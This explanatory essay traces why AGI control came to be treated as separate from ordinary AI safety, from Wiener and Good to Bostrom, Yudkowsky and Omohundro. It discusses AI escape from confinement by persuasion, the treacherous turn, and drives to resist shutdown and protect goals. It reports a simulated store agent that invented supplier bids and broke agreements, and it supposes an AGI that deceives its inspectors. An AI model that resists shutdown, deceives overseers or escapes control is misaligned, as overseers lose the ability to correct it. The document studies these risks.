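# The AGI control problem and general AI safety: why they were separated, and what followed

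## What do "AI safety", "AGI" and "the control problem" mean?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from a credit model rejecting qualified applicants to a future in which people can no longer direct or switch off machines more capable than themselves. Since about 2000, a group of writers has argued that keeping such machines under human control is a separate problem, which the methods that make ordinary AI systems safe will not solve. The best known of these writers are Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Others think it is a mistake to separate the two problems. The debate is hard to follow without knowing its vocabulary, partly because several of the main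 terms have more than one meaning.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI is competent only in one restricted domain, such as chess or loan scoring, though it can outperform the best humans there. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it could not play checkers, let alone drive a car. They compare such programs to animals: bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver cannot learn to build a hive, while a human can learn to do both by watching.

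An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that equals or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, including new ones. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) define intelligence more formally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They chose this definition because it bears on control. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the much more intelligent one will typically get its way. The definition also makes generality a matter of degree. Driving a car is a more general task than chess, and AlphaZero, a single DeepMind program that mastered several board games, was more general than Deep Blue but still far from AGI.

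Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. A machine that only matched people would not qualify, though it could soon do so if it thought much faster than they do. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

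Nobody has settled where AGI begins. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that a survey two decades ago collected over seventy definitions of intelligence. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale places frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", while most older conceptions of AGI correspond to a higher level. A definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, discussed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the concept has become more watered down as it has become mainstream.

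So two people can agree on what every current system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Whether or not people call it AGI, a general-purpose model (a single trained model that people use for many tasks, such as a large language model) is not narrow like Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

### The broad and the restricted sense of "AI safety"

In its broad sense, AI safety covers all harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count a project as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. By that definition, research on biased algorithms and privacy is as much a part of AI safety as research on machines that escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, also uses the term broadly and includes deliberate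 misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point this out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, but they would prefer to keep "safety" for unintended harm and call defence against attackers "security".

In its restricted sense, "AI safety" covers only or mainly catastrophe from advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of Dalrymple and colleagues, who in 2024 described "The AI Safety Problem" as the danger that sufficiently advanced AI will end the human species or permanently strip it of power. A single text can use both senses. Wikipedia's entry, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it, defines the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

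The restricted sense of "AI safety" is at least as old as the phrase. According to Lin and colleagues, early AI safety was mostly about hypothetical AGI, but the term widened as machine-learning systems spread and researchers began studying the accidents those systems might cause. Which sense the field should adopt is still disputed.

### Friendly AI, the control problem, alignment and AGI safety

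"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early name for a general AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Bostrom's "control problem" is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its developers want. The two differ because developers can want terrible things. A superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator would solve the control problem from the dictator's point of view, but it would not be Friendly. Bostrom also considered more kinds of solution than Friendly AI, which concerns only a system's motivation. He distinguished capability control, which prevents harm by limiting what a system can do, from motivation selection, which prevents harm by shaping what it tries to do.

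"Alignment" is now the most common term. It means making a system's goals or behaviour match what its developers, users or humanity intend, though there is much disagreement about whose intentions should count. The definition doesn't require AGI, so engineers can also try to align a customer-service chatbot.

Some writers treat control and alignment as one problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave his 2019 book the subtitle *AI and the Problem of Control*, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes its central challenge as aligning machine objectives with human values. Other writers separate the two. The forum post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* defines control as tools that leave an agent's own decision-making unchanged, such as monitoring or a kill switch, and alignment as anything that shapes that decision-making directly. People could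 then have either, both or neither, so a badly aligned system might be safely boxed in, and a well-aligned one might be impossible to stop if it made a mistake. The post's "control" is close to Bostrom's capability control, so it covers only part of the solution, whereas Bostrom uses the word for the whole problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes a similar split in its keyword list, which puts "AI control" and "shutdown problem" under one heading and "value misalignment" and "reward hacking" under another. "AI control" has also recently gained a narrower technical sense, for work on keeping a system safe even if its goals turn out to be bad.

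"AGI safety" is wider than the control problem. The review by Everitt and colleagues covers how to give an AGI the right goals, and corrigibility, which is whether an AGI will cooperate when people try to repair it. It also covers security against attackers and the legal, economic and military consequences of AGI. Some researchers use "AGI safety" more loosely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Samuel Bowman, who treats it as interchangeable with "AI safety", and they read Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as using it for the whole field in its restricted sense.

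Officials tend to speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, is stricter and says that regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a broader definition, which appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On its face, a single misbehaving model could meet that definition without any catastrophe.

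### A loan-scoring model and an agent that runs a company

In a thought experiment by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a bank uses a machine-learning model to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the model isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping, and when ten applicants whom human judges rate as equally qualified apply, the model accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. The cause may be that the model uses home addresses, some of which are in poor districts and so indirectly indicate race. An auditor may be able to discover this by inspecting the model if it is a decision tree, but finding the cause may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network.

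In a similar case, the student-loan company Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One input was the average default rate of the applicant's college, which made the model more likely to penalise black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest agreed to stop using that variable, to write and maintain policies for lawful use of AI, and to report regularly to the office.

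In the loan case, failure is a pattern across many decisions, so no single rejection proves it. Applicants, auditors and state lawyers notice it. They correct it by removing a variable, retraining the model or withdrawing it, and the model does nothing to prevent this. The obstacles are human, since a lender may not look for the pattern and the law may not require it to. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective that July, that removes "disparate impact" from its regulation on equal credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading.

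Suppose the owner of a company puts a general agent in charge of it and tells the agent to make money. A general agent is a system that carries out long sequences of actions toward a goal with little supervision. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, tried this on a small scale by putting a version of the language model Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The instructions, which Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told Claude to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In a second phase, with newer models, it was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire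 an employee as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage.

Staff noticed each of these failures, usually because they were in the conversation. Anthropic improved the prompts, displayed what each item had cost, and required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also did not give the agent a means of payment, so a human had to approve every purchase, which is a very simple form of capability control. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic attributed its blind spots to the fact that it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper.

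Those were failures of competence and gullibility, and agents still have them. In one run of *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which models run a simulated online store, an agent mistook day 285 for the last day and stopped filling vacant slots with 83 days left. More capable models can also go wrong in a different way. In 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, with a mean final balance of $11,182, while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly warns that a simulation does not show how the model would act in a live business. Still, the agent was doing well by the measure it had, and an owner who watched only the balance would have seen nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the real-world project led to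 AI-run stores and cafes within a year, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about the same case with a far more capable agent and a far larger company. Money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to seek both. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. An agent that pursued profit in this way might have reason to prevent its own replacement. It might also behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to prevail, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It is unclear who would notice in time, or whether anyone could still correct the agent. Cotra's analogy in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire and supervise an adult to run it who understands the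 business far better than the child does. Nothing that happened in the office shop confirms this picture, since the shop's human staff understood it at least as well as the agent did.

### Three contrasts that writers often run together

The loan model and the company agent differ in more than whether the problems they pose are present or future. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to dividing problems this way because "near-term" and "long-term" combined several separate matters: how advanced a system is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. For the control problem, three distinctions need to be kept separate: whether the system is narrow or general, whether the danger is near or distant in time, and whether the harm is limited or catastrophic.

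People usually associate narrow systems with near-term, limited harm and general systems with distant, catastrophic harm. Many cases fit neither group. In Anthropic's shop, a present-day general system lost some money on tungsten. A narrow program built with today's technology could help start a nuclear war by misreading radar data and reporting a missile attack. The loan model does limited harm to each applicant, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. When a system exists is therefore a separate question from how long its effects last, since a current system can have effects that last for generations.

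Confusing the contrasts has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount that Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. The actual dispute was about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's joint paper does not rely on a date either. They base the separation on generality, and say that making a system safe across many situations that nobody can predict in advance is a "qualitatively different class of problem". If they are right, the difference begins wherever systems become general enough, however soon that happens and however large the first failures are.

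## When was control of a general machine first set apart from ordinary AI safety?

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains the clearest early statement that controlling a general machine is a separate problem. The fear behind it was much older, and engineers had by then worked on the safety of ordinary software for decades. The mathematicians and novelists who wrote about machines surpassing people took little notice of that work, though one of them, Norbert Wiener, had described a problem that both groups shared.

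### Machines that might surpass people

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed the prospect in two radio talks. In one he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but said that we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. In the other he predicted that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant this prediction. He did not explain how machines that people could switch off would take control.

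Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, gave a more definite account of how control might fail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a checkers program that used past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener then pointed out that people control things by feedback, which means seeing what is happening and correcting it. They can't usefully stop a machine unless they know in time that it needs stopping, and if it works much faster than they do, they may understand what it was doing only after it has finished. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

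One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. Another was a machine for fighting nuclear war, which would have to learn from war games because enough real experience to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

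None of these machines is general. Wiener said that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because speed, learning and a badly stated purpose are enough. His paper therefore contains most of the control problem but doesn't treat control of a general machine as a separate problem. Only his comparison with slavery depends on how capable the machine is. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

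I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, moved the discussion to machines far above the human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the passage usually leave this condition out. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to solve the control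 problem, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any way of controlling it.

Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. In 1970 Good explained why a power switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend who should operate it, and ensure that they were well paid and old enough not to worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He also called for an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

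Good had nonetheless opened his 1966 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and doubted that anyone could control it. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines physically or binding them with rules, so that people could examine and use their results safely. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked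 in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

Vinge objected to built-in rules for a different reason. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This leaves open whether a safe machine is technically possible, but Vinge worried that even if it were, nobody would pay for it. The two proposals he rejected are early forms of what Bostrom would later call capability control and motivation selection.

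Novelists reached some of these ideas before academics did. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), listed in lukeprog's timeline, an intelligent computer worm fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. This is very close to the treacherous turn. In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would greatly extend human abilities. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on the list whether humans could understand posthumans at all, and both Vinge and the young Yudkowsky took part. According to lukeprog, Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed many ideas from the list in their published work.

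### Software that must not hurt anyone

Engineers working on machine safety focused on bugs and accidents. Tests can reveal errors but can't show that none remain, so from the late 1960s computer scientists such as Tony Hoare developed methods for proving that a program meets its specification. But a program proven to meet its specification can still do harm if the specification is wrong.

Nancy Leveson, one of the founders of software system safety, studied how that happens in practice. This engineering tradition treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations. Her best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The manufacturer had left out the hardware safety devices used in earlier models and relied on software instead. In their 1993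 investigation, Leveson and Clark Turner found specific programming errors, but they did not think that fixing each one as it turned up would have made the machine safe. The manufacturer had trusted its software too much and had been slow to take reports of injuries seriously.

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (who later tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey) raised the question for AI agents in *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them credibly safe. They had in mind software agents that could carry out tasks on a user's computer. Such an agent, told to free some disk space, might delete files the user needed.

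Weld and Etzioni built harm avoidance into the part of the program that chooses plans, so that users would not have to list every exception in every request. One constraint, "dont-disturb", forbids any plan that would make a protected condition false. Another, "restore", lets the agent change something temporarily, as long as it puts it back afterwards. They did not claim to have captured the whole idea of harm, and someone still had to write down what to protect.

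Wiener's bottle factory and this file-deleting agent both follow their instructions and cause harm that nobody thought to rule out. The two lines of work differ in whether people can still correct the machine afterward. Weld and Etzioni's agent does not look for a way around "dont-disturb", and if the rule is too loose, a programmer can tighten it. Good's machine chooses its own operators, and Vinge's prisoner talks its way out of the house. Leveson could draw lessons from the Therac-25 because the accidents ended and people could change the next machine. Good and Vinge worried about an accident after which nobody could make such changes.

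### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes its mission as building such a system safely, for the enormous good it could do. But in blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once expected any superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it. On that view, there is no control problem, and it makes sense to build superintelligence quickly.

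By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, he thought goodness had to be designed in. In his default scenario, as Burden recounts it, the first AI able to modify itself would rapidly become superintelligent and gain nearly absolute physical power over the world, so the outcome would depend on how it chose to use that power. Under his design, the AI's main goal would be to become more Friendly, and it would treat its current idea of Friendliness as something to revise from experience. This would give it a reason to accept correction that an AI certain of its goal would not have. If its programmers told it that it had misunderstood Friendliness, that would be evidence about what Friendliness is.

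In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a way to decide what the AI's goal should be. The AI would carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agreed. Burden points out that Yudkowsky left many questions open, including how much agreement this requires, and that he meant it as a design philosophy, not a blueprint. Yudkowsky has said that most of what he wrote before 2002 is obsolete.

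The Singularity Institute eventually stopped trying to build AI and turned to the dangers of other people building it, though Burden could not establish exactly when. In a later statement of its aims, the institute wanted to work out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad", and attributed the danger to AI systems' indifference to people rather than to malice. Histories also disagree about when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Burden gives 2012, but the institute announced the new name in January 2013. In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which covered other threats to humanity's future as well as AI.

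### Bostrom's "quite distinct" problem

In a 2003 paper, two years before his institute opened, Bostrom claimed that the ethical issues raised by superintelligence are "quite distinct" from those of current automation and information systems. He gave eight reasons why superintelligence "is not just another technology". He did not group them, but some are about how much such a machine would change the world and others are about whether anyone could control it.

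| Reason | What Bostrom had in mind | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Last invention | It would do research better than any human | Impact |
| Faster progress in every field | New weapons, space travel, an end to ageing and disease | Impact |
| More advanced successors | It could improve its hardware and its own source code | Both |
| Easy copying | Apart from hardware, a second copy costs almost nothing | Impact |
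| Sudden arrival | The step up from human level might take days | Both |
| Autonomy | It would make its own plans, and so be more than a tool | Control |
| Non-human motives | Its only goal might be to make paperclips | Control |
| Non-human psyche | It might make mistakes that no human would make | Control |

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make, and people could copy it. These features raise the stakes, but high stakes alone do not make a problem different in kind. Engineers use the same methods for a nuclear reactor as for a toaster, but apply them more strictly. Autonomy and strange motives are better grounds for separating the control problem from ordinary AI safety, but a machine could have both without being superintelligent. In 2003 they seemed specific to superintelligence partly because Bostrom's example of an existing system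 was the chess computer Deep Blue.

Power connects the two groups of reasons. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is just a nuisance if its owner can switch it off. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence's skill at planning and the technologies it could develop might leave it without a rival and able to "thwart any attempt" to stop it. Even on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. As preliminary experimental evidence, he cited games in which Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded people to release him. Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so others can learn from the games only that some people gave in.

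Bostrom's remedy, citing Yudkowsky, was to make friendliness the machine's top goal. He argued that a machine with that goal would keep it, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. Similarly, someone who cares about you does not try to become a person who wants to hurt you. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker would resist any attempt to give it a better goal. The argument requires a machine with an explicit goal structure and one identifiable top goal. Bostrom accepted that humans may not have such a structure, and took this as a reason to build a superintelligence that does.

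He concluded that humanity would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which surprises people who know only his later work. He thought that if superintelligence was possible, someone would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face that risk anyway. A superintelligence could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1988.

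The argument works only if waiting does little to make superintelligence safer. If another twenty years of research would greatly improve the odds of giving it the right goal, those years might be worth the extra exposure to the risks of nanotechnology. Bostrom later gave this possibility much more weight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wanted progress on the control problem to come ahead of progress on capability, and he counted time to prepare as a reason for superintelligence to arrive later.

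### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and a new name

In 2008 Yudkowsky put his case to a wider academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which the builders give the AI the goal they intended and it turns out to be a bad one, from technical failure, in which the AI doesn't have the goal they think it has. He illustrated the second with a story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather. The army could discard the network when it failed, but Yudkowsky feared that a general AI with the same kind of fault might seem to work until it was powerful enough for the fault to matter.

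In *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason to expect conflict. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off if it were good enough at pursuing its goal, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to acquire more computing power to improve its play, and protect its goal from alteration, since it would win fewer games with a different goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom later developed the idea into instrumental convergence.

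Deep Blue never resisted its operators, and Omohundro's argument does not imply that it should have, because Deep Blue knew nothing about power switches or anything else outside the board. The chess-playing robot in the example has a narrow goal, but it needs general knowledge to see that being switched off would interfere with that goal. The dangerous chess player therefore differs from the harmless one in how general its knowledge is. The argument also assumes that the machine chooses actions by how well they serve a fixed goal. Burden doubts that humans do this and thinks it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would.

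Omohundro presented his paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but it became widely known through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who edited a book with that title in 2007. Good and Bostrom had described the dangerous machine by how far it surpassed people. The term "AGI" drew the boundary by breadth instead, so it could include a machine only as capable as a person. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 paper in the journal *Topoi*, Yampolskiy and Fox still called it a "new term of art" and used it for AI at roughly human level or above. They noted that some writers restricted it to AI engineered from scratch, which excluded copies of human brains.

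### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, criticized machine ethics, a field that had grown quickly in the previous decade. They complained that most of its papers argued about whether to give machines Kantian, utilitarian or some other human ethics, and dealt with machines no more intelligent than people.

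They argued for several reasons that this would not make a superintelligence safe. A machine cleverer than its makers could find a way around any rule it had no motive to follow. A machine that predicted people's moral judgments perfectly might still have no motive to act on them. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people need only care whether robots obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and want the benefits of cooperation, and that a machine far more powerful than the state would have neither reason to obey.

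Yampolskiy and Fox instead proposed what they called "AI safety engineering". In the short term it included confinement, which they treated as a computer security problem. People would ask a confined AI only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, might ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the AI would have no chance to put anything harmful into it, because people designed both candidates. The answer would also be so short that it would be hard to hide a message in it. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox regarded confinement as a stopgap that a superintelligence might defeat.

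Their long-term aim was a safety mechanism that would still work after a system had redesigned itself thousands of times without human help. Ideally, each version would prove that its successor was safe. They acknowledged that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, was a serious obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so an AI may be unable to prove that a successor which reasons as it does can be trusted.

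The demand for proof resembles software verification, but Hoare's methods check a program against written requirements. Yampolskiy and Fox's requirement was the whole range of human values, which nobody knew how to write down. They mentioned Weld and Etzioni only in a list of works that Asimov's laws had inspired or provoked. They still hoped that techniques for identifying software agents, first used on narrow AI such as malware, might gradually develop into methods for more powerful systems.

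They distinguished most firmly between research on narrow AI and research on AGI. Work on narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, was in their view "certainly ethical" and posed no existential risk, but they considered AGI research without careful safety design in advance unethical. They wanted review boards, like those that examine medical experiments, to classify proposals and restrict any that might lead to AGI, with a ban if necessary.

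If such a board judged proposals by the task they set out to automate, it would probably have approved the research that led to general-purpose language models. As Burden explains, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and earlier generations handled single tasks such as translation. That work looked much like spellchecking. Researchers then trained larger models on far more text and found that a single model could translate, summarise, do arithmetic and hold a conversation.

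## Why would safety methods for narrow systems fail for a general one?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (circulated as a draft in 2011 and published in 2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers make ordinary machines safe by foreseeing what could happen to them, and that nobody can do this for a machine that will work in situations nobody has thought of. A single model whose users decide what it is for, which did not exist when the paper was written, presents this difficulty. A review board could have examined a spellchecker, a translator and a summariser one at a time, but it could not have examined every use of such a model.

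### From a toaster to Deep Blue

An engineer who designs a toaster imagines what the heating element will do to bread. The toaster contains no representation of its purpose, so if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. A nuclear reactor is much harder to design, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the method is the same. Engineers picture particular events, such as a valve or computer failing or the core overheating, and design the reactor so that none of them leads to disaster.

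In a local specification of safe behaviour, the designers decide in advance what the machine should do in each situation. Nobody could have built Deep Blue that way, because there are far too many chess positions to list. Even if the programmers had entered the move they thought best in each one, the program would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To beat Kasparov, they had to give up predicting the program's moves. They could still predict, with good reason, that the moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess count as won. A specification like this is non-local because it describes the distant consequences of the machine's behaviour without specifying the behaviour itself.

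So the distinction between local and non-local specification is not the same as the one between narrow and general systems, since Deep Blue used a non-local specification but was very narrow. It was harmless for reasons that have little to do with how its programmers specified its goal. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so there was no risk of stating the goal badly. And Deep Blue could only output chess moves, so a surprising choice might lose the game but could not hurt anybody.

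### Contexts that nobody listed

A general system has neither of these protections. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it to human beings, who do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which evolution prepared them for. People have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to deal with a vacuum. An AGI would likewise act in contexts that neither its designers nor its users had imagined, and it might be impossible to specify which actions would be good in all of them. The designers would have to specify acceptable consequences instead, with a requirement like "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". To meet that requirement, a system must work out the consequences of its own actions, which no toaster does.

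Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers of a general AI to an engineer who admits to having no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but insists that the design is very safe. They doubt that anyone could offer a better guarantee for a general intelligence. Inspectors might confirm that the system was searching for solutions people would consider ethical, but they could not predict which solution it would find, and their inspection would be useful only if an unsafe system would fail it.

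They draw three conclusions about how AI ethics, especially for AGI, will differ from the ethics of machines that do not think:

1. People may be unable to predict the system's specific behaviour, even if the programmers do everything right, and will have to assess its safety without such predictions.
2. Verifying safety becomes harder, because inspectors must find out what the system is trying to do. They cannot check that it behaves safely in every context.
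3. Ethical reasoning itself becomes something that engineers have to build.

Verifying what a system is trying to do is the hardest of these to put into practice. The general-purpose models that companies have since built are enormous neural networks, and if the mortgage model were a neural network, an auditor might never trace its bias. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be predictable to the people they govern, as courts are when they follow precedent. A system that finds its own solutions to new problems will often be less predictable than that.

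Local rules may also be more useful than the argument implies. People are general intelligences, and employers control them partly by such rules. A cashier may not take money from the till, even if she thinks she could do good with it. The rule forbids some ways of doing her job badly without specifying how to do it well. Withholding a means of payment from Anthropic's shopkeeping agent was a similar restriction, and it covered even purchases nobody had foreseen. A list of forbidden acts will have gaps, and this approach works only if the system does not search for them. But the alternative, a system that chooses actions by their distant consequences, is the kind that Omohundro expected to resist being switched off.

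### Intelligent, general and artificial

*Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering*, a 2014 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument by taking each word of "artificial general intelligence" in turn. Because an AGI is intelligent, it will tend to be complex, adaptive and able to act on its own, and it will have a large impact wherever people use it. Because it is general, people will have reasons to use it in more and more environments, so it will be hard to build a realistic test environment or write complete requirements. Because it is artificial, it will differ from human agents, so its designers will be misled by their intuitions about how intelligent beings behave.

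Some evidence suggests that users behave as MIRI expected. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, studied a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. This count can only go up, which makes the doubling less striking, and the tasks may have been new only to those users. Still, these users did not stick to one purpose.

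A MIRI post concedes that AGI is in many ways an extreme case of ordinary AI safety problems. Engineers already found adaptive software hard to verify, and a Mars rover has to make irreversible decisions by itself because nobody can pilot it directly from Earth. The post quotes a 2012 paper on Air Force flight systems, in which Hinchman and colleagues describe full testing of complex autonomous systems as becoming impossible. Engineers can then say only that a system appears safe after a given amount of testing.

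The post nevertheless denies that AGI safety is just an extension of narrow AI safety. One reason is that an AGI's model of the world would include its programmers. Unlike an ordinary bug, an AGI could therefore choose actions to influence what its programmers believe, and might look safer during an inspection than it was.

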